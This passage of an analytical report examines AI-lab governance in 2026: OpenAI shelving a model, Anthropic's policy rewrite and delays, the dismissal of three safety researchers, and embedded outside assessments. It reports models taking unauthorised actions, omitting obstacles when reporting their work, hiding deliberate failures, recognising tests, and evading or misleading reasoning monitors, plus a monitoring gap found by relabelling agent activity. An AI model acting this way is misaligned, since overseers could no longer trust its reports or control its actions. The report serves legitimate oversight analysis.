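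The remaining explanations are commercial. If OpenAI had a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ready to announce, it could drop the flagship and still offer customers something new, and further training of the base model would recover some of the investment. The company was also short of capacity. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman later said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. These facts explain why OpenAI could cancel the release without too much commercial damage, or why October might have been difficult anyway. They would explain the decision itself only if the executives had used the test results as a pretext.

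Internal records from before and after the tests could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The evaluators' findings | Messages in which executives still intended to launch in October until they read the results |
| The agent incidents | A freeze on new agent models that predates the results, or a pass mark raised after 20 September |
| The training pause | A repair schedule that would have met the October date if training had continued |
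| The investigations | Legal advice against the release, written before the results |
| Altman's support for slower development | A proposal from him to hold back a flagship, made before he saw the results |
| A cheaper model and a reusable base | An earlier product plan that gave GPT-6.1 Sol the October launch |
| A shortage of computing power | Forecasts that OpenAI could not serve the model to customers in October |

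Some of these records may emerge in court. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of control

Even a complete record might not show who would have prevailed in a dispute. Suppose an observer thinks two accounts of OpenAI are equally likely. In the first, the company shelves any model that its evaluators oppose. In the second, the executives ignore the evaluators. The evaluators then oppose a model, and the company shelves it. If there was a 90 per cent chance that the executives would have wanted to shelve it anyway, the observer should raise the probability of the first account only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If there was a 10 per cent chance, the observer should raise it to about 91 per cent.

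Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figure is closer. The October plan suggests that the executives wanted to launch, while the incidents and Altman's speeches suggest that they already had doubts. Or they may have wanted to launch until the evaluators persuaded them not to. In that case the evaluators would have had real influence, but it would have depended on the executives' willingness to be persuaded.

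The case would be harder if Altman read the same results and still wanted the October launch. No one has reported that OpenAI's leadership considered overruling the Safety Advisory Group on Astra. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 although evaluators wanted more time, and released an update to it in 2025 despite testers' doubts.

### The November requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra

On the day the Journal's story appeared, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that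 it could not yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

In its statement of 18 November, OpenAI said it now wanted stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training and accepted that this would slow releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training environments for its most advanced models would have no live internet access. The September pause had lasted 11 days, and staff could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI also monitored all internal use of models with tools.

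Anthropic had applied a burden of proof to the launch of Claude Opus 4, and safety cases would extend it to training. But OpenAI would still judge whether the evidence was good enough, so its executives could accept a weak argument.

OpenAI's next flagship makes it harder to interpret the standard the company applied in September. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later in the autumn. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

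The decline in honest reporting may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have cared more about unauthorised actions, trusted its new monitoring to catch the rest, or lowered its standard for release. GPT-6.1 Astra's scores would help decide between these explanations. Barez warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause. That warning is more serious for a model that recognises tests. If OpenAI's evaluators objected to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the executives overruled them, but no public account describes such an objection.

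## Anthropic's rewritten policy and delayed releases in 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no known rule required it to. Anthropic had put itself in a similar position in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Nine months later, it was holding back new models and had postponed training its next one. Anthropic could still pause without the promise, but the decision now depended more on its executives' judgment.

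### What version 3.0 changed

Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. If the safeguards were not ready, the company had to weaken the model or postpone the launch, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

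Version 3.0 made the promise depend on competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) says Anthropic may release a model it has classed as dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. These conditions differ, since a company can be well ahead of rivals whose models are also dangerous, but both depend on information that evaluators do not control. Anthropic's evaluators know more than anyone about what Claude can do, but executives and product staff are at least as well placed to judge whether the company has a significant lead.

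Version 3.0 relies mainly on publication in place of the promise. Anthropic issues the Risk Reports described earlier and a "frontier safety roadmap" of planned safety work. Outsiders can criticise both, but Anthropic writes them. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi values the reports because they often contain facts that embarrass the developers, but he doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

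A company spokeswoman told Time that government policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth" while federal discussion of safety had made little progress. She denied any link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argues the case more fully in later writing. He wants a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that safe practices are commercially viable and others copy them to attract staff and customers. In his argument, the leading company has the most influence, so a company that stops alone loses some of its ability to improve the others' practices.

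Critics had expected a change like version 3.0. In February 2024 a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company predicted that voluntary rules would work only until AI approached human level, when competition would override them, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A year later, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported a similar worry, that companies would abandon such policies "when they matter most". Anthropic dropped its promise in the same month that it first had Mythos-class models, which were good enough at hacking to need new safeguards.

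The underlying dispute is whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of AI development. If it is, a promise that could take Anthropic out of the race might do harm. thezvi replies that a company racing to lead on safety also pushes its rivals to race on capabilities, and that Amodei accepts that the strategy works to some extent from second place. The critics have a strong point about the new condition. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead may seldom apply.

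### Models held back before and after

Anthropic had held models back before it had a written policy. In 2022 Amodei decided not to release the first Claude, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

The better evidence about evaluators comes from February 2025. Safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed for rigorous tests. After almost a week they concluded that the model was weaker than they had feared, and Anthropic launched it after a slight delay that Amodei called "painful".

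This is a good example of evaluators informing a decision. The chief executive had strong reasons to launch, and the team's warning changed his plan. The team then reported a result that weakened its own warning. Evaluators trying to steer him towards restriction would have been tempted to play down that result. However, the delay was short, and the policy then in force might have required a delay if the tests had gone badly.

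The first long delay after the rewrite involved the Mythos models. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The delay shows that Anthropic would still hold back a valuable model without the old promise. But a company with a lead of several months could wait without falling behind, and version 3.0 calls for more caution from a company in that position.

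By autumn Anthropic's lead was less certain. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market listing filing, thezvi wrote that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A delay in November would therefore be a harder test of Anthropic's caution.

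### The essay of 30 November

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He still thought stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted to slow it enough to keep it safe. He proposed legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily, including three delays.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, or filters. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In a separate internal delay, Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

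The last delay was to pretraining, the initial stage of training, which Anthropic moved from November to January for its next model. Johnson applies this six-week delay to the paused release, but three other reports apply it to pretraining: WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story; Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*; and Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The difference matters because the possible extension in January also applies to pretraining, while the pause on releases has no set end date and lasts until the filters are good enough.

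Anthropic wanted to use the six-week training delay to make its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) harder to steal and to improve alignment. It was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller-scale research would continue.

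Amodei also announced an experimental rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The wait gives evaluators some protected time before a new model contributes to its successor. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, a problem this rule addresses.

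### What "not yet at the standard" means

Someone at Anthropic measured the filters and found them inadequate, but press accounts of the essay don't identify the testers or the tests, or give any scores. The "we" in "we found" could be the evaluation team, the engineers who build the filters, or staff who had watched real attackers get past the filters.

It is also unclear what had changed. A filter can fail because attackers have found a way round it, because the company has become more cautious, or because a new model is more dangerous. Suppose, as an example of the last cause, that a filter stops 98 out of 100 attempts to misuse a model, and Anthropic accepts the harm from the other two. If a new model makes each successful attempt ten times as damaging, the filter can miss only two attempts in 1,000 if the expected harm is to stay the same. It would then fail with the new model even if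 testers again reported that it stopped 98 per cent of attempts.

Anthropic set the standard itself, as Amodei's "we believe" suggests, and he and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a launch meets it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the listing documents describe such decisions as judgement calls and warn that filters may become outdated or be disabled by accident. Unlike the restrictions on Claude Opus 4, the November 2026 pause does not follow from any published threshold.

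### Staff fears and the companies' replies

Six days before the essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many staff at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people described the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, sometimes impossible, to control in tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to keep such models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

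Employees with direct knowledge of the matter feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It said it had already delayed pretraining to improve security.

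The pretraining delay dates from at least a month earlier, so the Axios report cannot have caused it. Anthropic stated in its listing documents of 26 October that it had "recently" postponed pretraining by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter. The start date of the release pause is not public. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began later or covered only stronger models. Amodei announced the pause a few days after the report, but that timing is not evidence that the report prompted it.

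The employees' fears are evidence of distrust, but Mills does not describe a release that executives ordered against evaluators' advice, or say how many of her sources test models. The employees' decision to talk to a reporter suggests some of them doubted they could prevail inside the company. It also gained them the outside support that Bendor and Hammond thought could strengthen subordinates. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Executives have more to lose by ignoring their staff if they expect them to testify to Congress.

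### What the delays cost and what they gain

Of the three delays, the pause on releases probably costs Anthropic the most in the short run. thezvi puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, a rate he considers slow for Anthropic. The company had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Many of these costs are fixed, while customers pay by usage, so Anthropic still has large bills when it holds back a finished model. Postponing pretraining costs little at first, because the delayed model would not have earned anything for months.

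The listing, which raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, added to the pressure. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then fell to about $1.3 trillion. On the morning of the Axios report, the shares dipped below their offer price before the market opened. New shareholders may well want new products, but they have limited power to demand them because, according to thezvi, a special class of share lets the founders largely keep control of the company. Amodei has more freedom to accept a loss than most chief executives of listed companies.

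Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day. Investors had also known about the pretraining delay since October. The rise makes it hard to argue that investors punished Anthropic for its caution, but it doesn't show that they rewarded the company.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. It could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, and it told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its business. In June it had suspended its Fable and Mythos systems after the American government claimed that users could get round their safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Launching another model with weak filters would have risked another suspension. Securing the weights protects Anthropic's most valuable property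 as well as the public. Amodei writes that many employees joined because of the company's responsible practices, so a reputation for caution also helps it recruit.

Amodei also asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more capable model to improve future ones, and to let regulators block training or deployment when safety falls behind. Such rules would slow his rivals too, so Anthropic would lose less ground to them by being cautious. By accepting smaller limits first, he made the request more believable. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules for the largest developers would let established firms shape the rules and keep newcomers out. That objection is a reason to examine the proposed law closely, but it does not show that the filters were adequate.

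### Evaluators' influence or executives' discretion

Executives seem to have delayed pretraining mostly at their own discretion. Evaluators could not have tested a model that did not yet exist, and Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Findings about earlier models may have persuaded him that alignment needed more work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to other teams, including security, after Claude took unauthorised actions in tests. But the delay's six-week length was management's estimate of how long the work would take.

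The evaluators may have had more influence over the internal model, because Anthropic restricted its use while testing continued. As with Claude Opus 4, unfinished testing led to caution. The release pause falls between these cases. A finding about the filters apparently led to the pause, so the evaluators are best described as informing the decision, but executives had wide discretion over how good the filters had to be.

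They were also receptive to bad news. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. A report that the filters were behind supported his public position, just as the poor results for GPT-6.1 Astra suited Altman. The pause would be stronger evidence of the evaluators' influence if Amodei had been planning a launch until he read their results, as he had been with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No public account describes his plans before the filters fell short.

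The old promise gave evaluators more protection if their chief executive changed his mind. If they found the safeguards inadequate, they could point to a published commitment that he would have had to break or amend in public. Now they have to persuade him that the danger outweighs losing ground to competitors. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how he would discover this. If a rival pulled ahead in the spring, Amodei could decide that the existing filters were good enough after all. Neither the filters' scores nor the standard is public, so outsiders would see only that releases had resumed.

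## OpenAI's evaluation team reorganised and three researchers dismissed, 2026

Evaluators who cannot cite a binding promise have to persuade their executives, who also decide which team they work in, whom they may talk to and whether they keep their jobs. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team, which had run the tests for catastrophic risks. That autumn the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

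### The Preparedness team since 2023

The team's first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, held the post for less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early spring 2025, also without a public announcement, saying he had missed hands-on work. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over all safety governance and that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

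The post had no permanent holder for about ten months. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised it at $550,000 a year plus equity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The new head would run evaluations, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. In February 2026 Altman gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, as The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported.

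So much turnover probably weakened the team. An executive who cannot check a warning has to judge it partly by the person who brings it, and none of these heads stayed long enough to build much of a track record.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded the team

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was reportedly about to leave, and an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" before its stock-market listing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Nobody seems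 to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed to work on AI systems that improve themselves (Adnkronos, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*).

OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Constantin added the denial to her article and noted that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement.

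Both sides therefore agree that senior staff now lead the work subject by subject. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists, which may be mostly a dispute about the word "team". OpenAI had already described the work in April 2025 as spread across several teams. Neither account covers whether the specialists still compare results and write a joint assessment, which would matter more.

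### One overview or closer expertise

Constantin's main concern was that no single team had all the information any longer. For example, a biology specialist who saw Astra's low scores in testing, but not the finding that it could hide deliberate failures from a monitor, would trust those scores too much.

If the specialists don't talk to one another, Jain and the Safety Advisory Group are the first people sure to see both results, and they may see only summaries. The reorganisation would then move influence from the evaluators to Jain, who combines their conclusions. The problem may be older than the reorganisation. In 2025 a former employee told Obsolete that safety information at OpenAI was "very siloed", which made it hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

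Dividing the team also has advantages. A cyber evaluator who sits with the engineers building cyber safeguards can show them exactly which attack got through, and will probably hear about new capabilities sooner. But he may report to a manager who has a launch to deliver. This is Drezner's trade-off again, in which a specialist inside a larger team has more chances to influence its work but less protection when he disagrees with it.

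The little evidence available suggests that bad news could still reach OpenAI's leaders. They restricted work on Astra about a week after the reported break-up, and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, both times after worrying test results. But those results were large and obvious. A divided organisation is more likely to miss a danger that appears only as small signs in several subjects.

### The three dismissals

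Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak studied how well people could monitor a model's reasoning, Balesni tested whether models behaved as intended, and Wang helped lead the work on safety cases. Before joining OpenAI, they had contributed to an influential paper on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The paper argued that developers should preserve the ability to read this reasoning because it can reveal what a model is planning.

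The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal reconstruction from late October, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, staff at AI companies discussed new model designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent it, without company secrets, to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation, and said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

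Meanwhile OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak the technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

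On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

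The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that three people, whom it did not name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The researchers named themselves and gave their own accounts a week later. OpenAI has answered them only in part:

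| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR, or a "third party", in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same as for Korbak |
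| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an 8 October open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source for The Information's article. They wrote that they had no reason to leak the information, because the article had damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and the three said Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time.

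OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the company had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, according to the text of their statement in the Financial Express. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

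### What neither side has proved

OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three gave confidential information to an outsider. It has not said publicly what the information was, who received it or which rule each researcher broke. The researchers say they never got a written explanation either. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

The researchers have not proved that OpenAI punished them for their opinions. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed his warnings about monitoring were the real reason. But OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism from him and his colleagues. While still an employee, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely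 to kill everyone. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes both posts.

The open letter does not mention Signal or the disappearing messages, which the Journal later revealed. The messages may be part of the breach OpenAI had in mind. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and Sutskever sent his 2023 memo about Altman in a disappearing email. But they destroy the record that could have cleared the researchers, and an employer looking for a leak has good reason to find such messages suspicious.

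In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers stress that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after signing the White House accord, which promised independent evaluation. The leak inquiry had begun before the accord, so the signing cannot have prompted the inquiry, although the timing looks bad.

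Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI seldom enforced, and executives may have enforced it because they were tired of these critics. Investigators also questioned other employees. If some of them had sent similar messages and kept their jobs, that would suggest selective punishment, but the case for retaliation would be much weaker if OpenAI treated everyone who sent such messages alike.

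### OpenAI's interest in secrecy

OpenAI has strong reasons to protect the information these researchers handled. A rival who learned how Astra was built could copy the design without paying for the research. Logs of a successful attack may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed. An AI company that could not control who saw such material would also be worse at protecting its models from theft, which is a safety problem.

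The leak about Astra could also have done a different kind of harm. Competitors who learn that a model gains power by revealing less of its reasoning may rush to build one like it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the three researchers all feared such a race. Even someone who cares only about safety might therefore want the company to punish such a leak.

A company can keep secrets and still have clear rules about what employees may share. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An Anthropic evaluator who wants to show METR a worrying transcript can look up whether that is allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for similarly clear rules, so that nobody would have to guess what they could share.

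### How a dismissal affects the people who stay

A dismissal can make colleagues more cautious even if it was justified, because they usually can't tell whether it was. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her employer punishes critics. The company then dismisses three critics without a specific explanation, which she considers five times as likely at a company that punishes critics as at one that does not. She should raise her estimate to about 36 per cent, so it is reasonable for her to be more cautious, even though she may be wrong about the company.

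The company could lower that estimate by publishing proof of what the three had done. It may be unable to, because the proof is confidential or because it owes former employees some privacy. OpenAI said it generally keeps such matters private. General assurances would lower the estimate much less. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, but thezvi points out that it would have expressed strong support whether or not it was sincere. As in Crawford and Sobel's game, a message conveys nothing if the sender would send it either way. thezvi suggests signals that are harder to fake, such as clear rules and visibly good careers for people who speak up.

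Fear of dismissal also changes what executives can learn from an evaluator's silence. In Grossman and Milgrom's models, silence from an evaluator who favours restriction is reassuring. It no longer is if he might be staying quiet to protect his job. An executive could therefore dismiss someone for good reasons and still know less about her company's AI models afterwards.

The effect depends on whose account the remaining staff believe. If they believe OpenAI, they may stop writing to outsiders on Signal but keep warning their managers. Evaluators would then keep their influence inside the company but lose some of the outside allies who can make a warning hard to ignore. If they believe the researchers, some will also soften their internal reports, much as intelligence analysts do when they know what a leader wants to hear.

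Staff who speak out also risk losing money, because they hold equity that may be worth a great deal after a stock-market listing. Until May 2024, OpenAI's terms also allowed it to take back stock options and required employees to remain silent. The Decoder reported that Altman said the company had removed those clauses so that employees would feel comfortable raising concerns. Without that change, the three might have found it much harder to publish their letter.

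Well-known researchers who are dismissed can probably find other work, but they lose access to unreleased models and, with it, most of their influence over the company's decisions. Korbak had been investigating why people found models like GPT-6.2 Astra harder to monitor. No public account connects the dismissals with Astra's release later that autumn, but by then Korbak could no longer argue about the release inside the company.

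### Whether colleagues stopped speaking

The direct evidence of a chilling effect comes from the researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. He may well be right, but he is a party to the dispute and did not name the colleagues. OpenAI's research leaders, who have just as clear an interest in the matter, said that critical debates about safety happened every day.

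In early October thezvi noticed that nobody at OpenAI was commenting publicly on the dismissals. In July, by contrast, 394 employees had signed a petition for slower AI development. The comparison is suggestive but not very fair, because most employees knew nothing about the leak inquiry, and signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than contradicting an employer about a dismissal. Fear had evidently not silenced everyone by late November, when Axios reported on the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Figures on how many concerns staff raised internally before and after the dismissals would be better evidence, but OpenAI has not published any.

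On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, so the researchers' most specific fear, that it would use their dismissal to stop working with METR, did not come true. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that all three researchers objected that the terms fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Balesni said that outside auditors were already bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. If so, OpenAI was offering narrow terms before it dismissed anyone, and the dismissals cannot fully explain them.

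California sued OpenAI on the same day. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and will continue to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state's account is right, the state will need employees who know what happened and are willing to testify.

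## Outside assessors who see the same evidence

Andrew Pettigrew could show that Jim Kenny had slanted his letters to the board because Pettigrew also knew what the technicians had told Kenny. Outsiders have seldom been able to compare reports with the underlying evidence in this way at an AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them tested models through a remote connection and relied on the developer for other information. In an embedded assessment, they can read the test logs, question the staff who ran the tests and see what a summary leaves out. Evaluators who hide results to steer a decision then risk exposure, and so do executives who misdescribe the results to the board.

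The first embedded assessments covered only how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally. They are better evidence of what outsiders can see than of how their review affects a release.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of its monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitors no longer covered it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote test would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another fault within 24 hours. The tester gave Anthropic a 26-page report, and some METR staff saw a redacted version. According to METR (2026), none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the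 risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

The agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October is much broader. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they conceal. Dario Amodei had promised "ongoing access", so there is no planned end date. CNA does not mention a right to take a finding to Anthropic's board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or a regulator, which leaves publication as METR's main recourse.

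Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent examiners that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the comparison works against Anthropic because large banks get teams of examiners, whereas six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

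METR has the highest of three levels of access. Assessors at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Doubts about biological weapons led to the restrictions on Claude Opus 4, so the assessor closest to that kind of decision has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

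### OpenAI's work with METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let outsiders in for two purposes in summer 2026. The better known was the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site instead of the planned two, after OpenAI agreed to further visits. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, but the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting.

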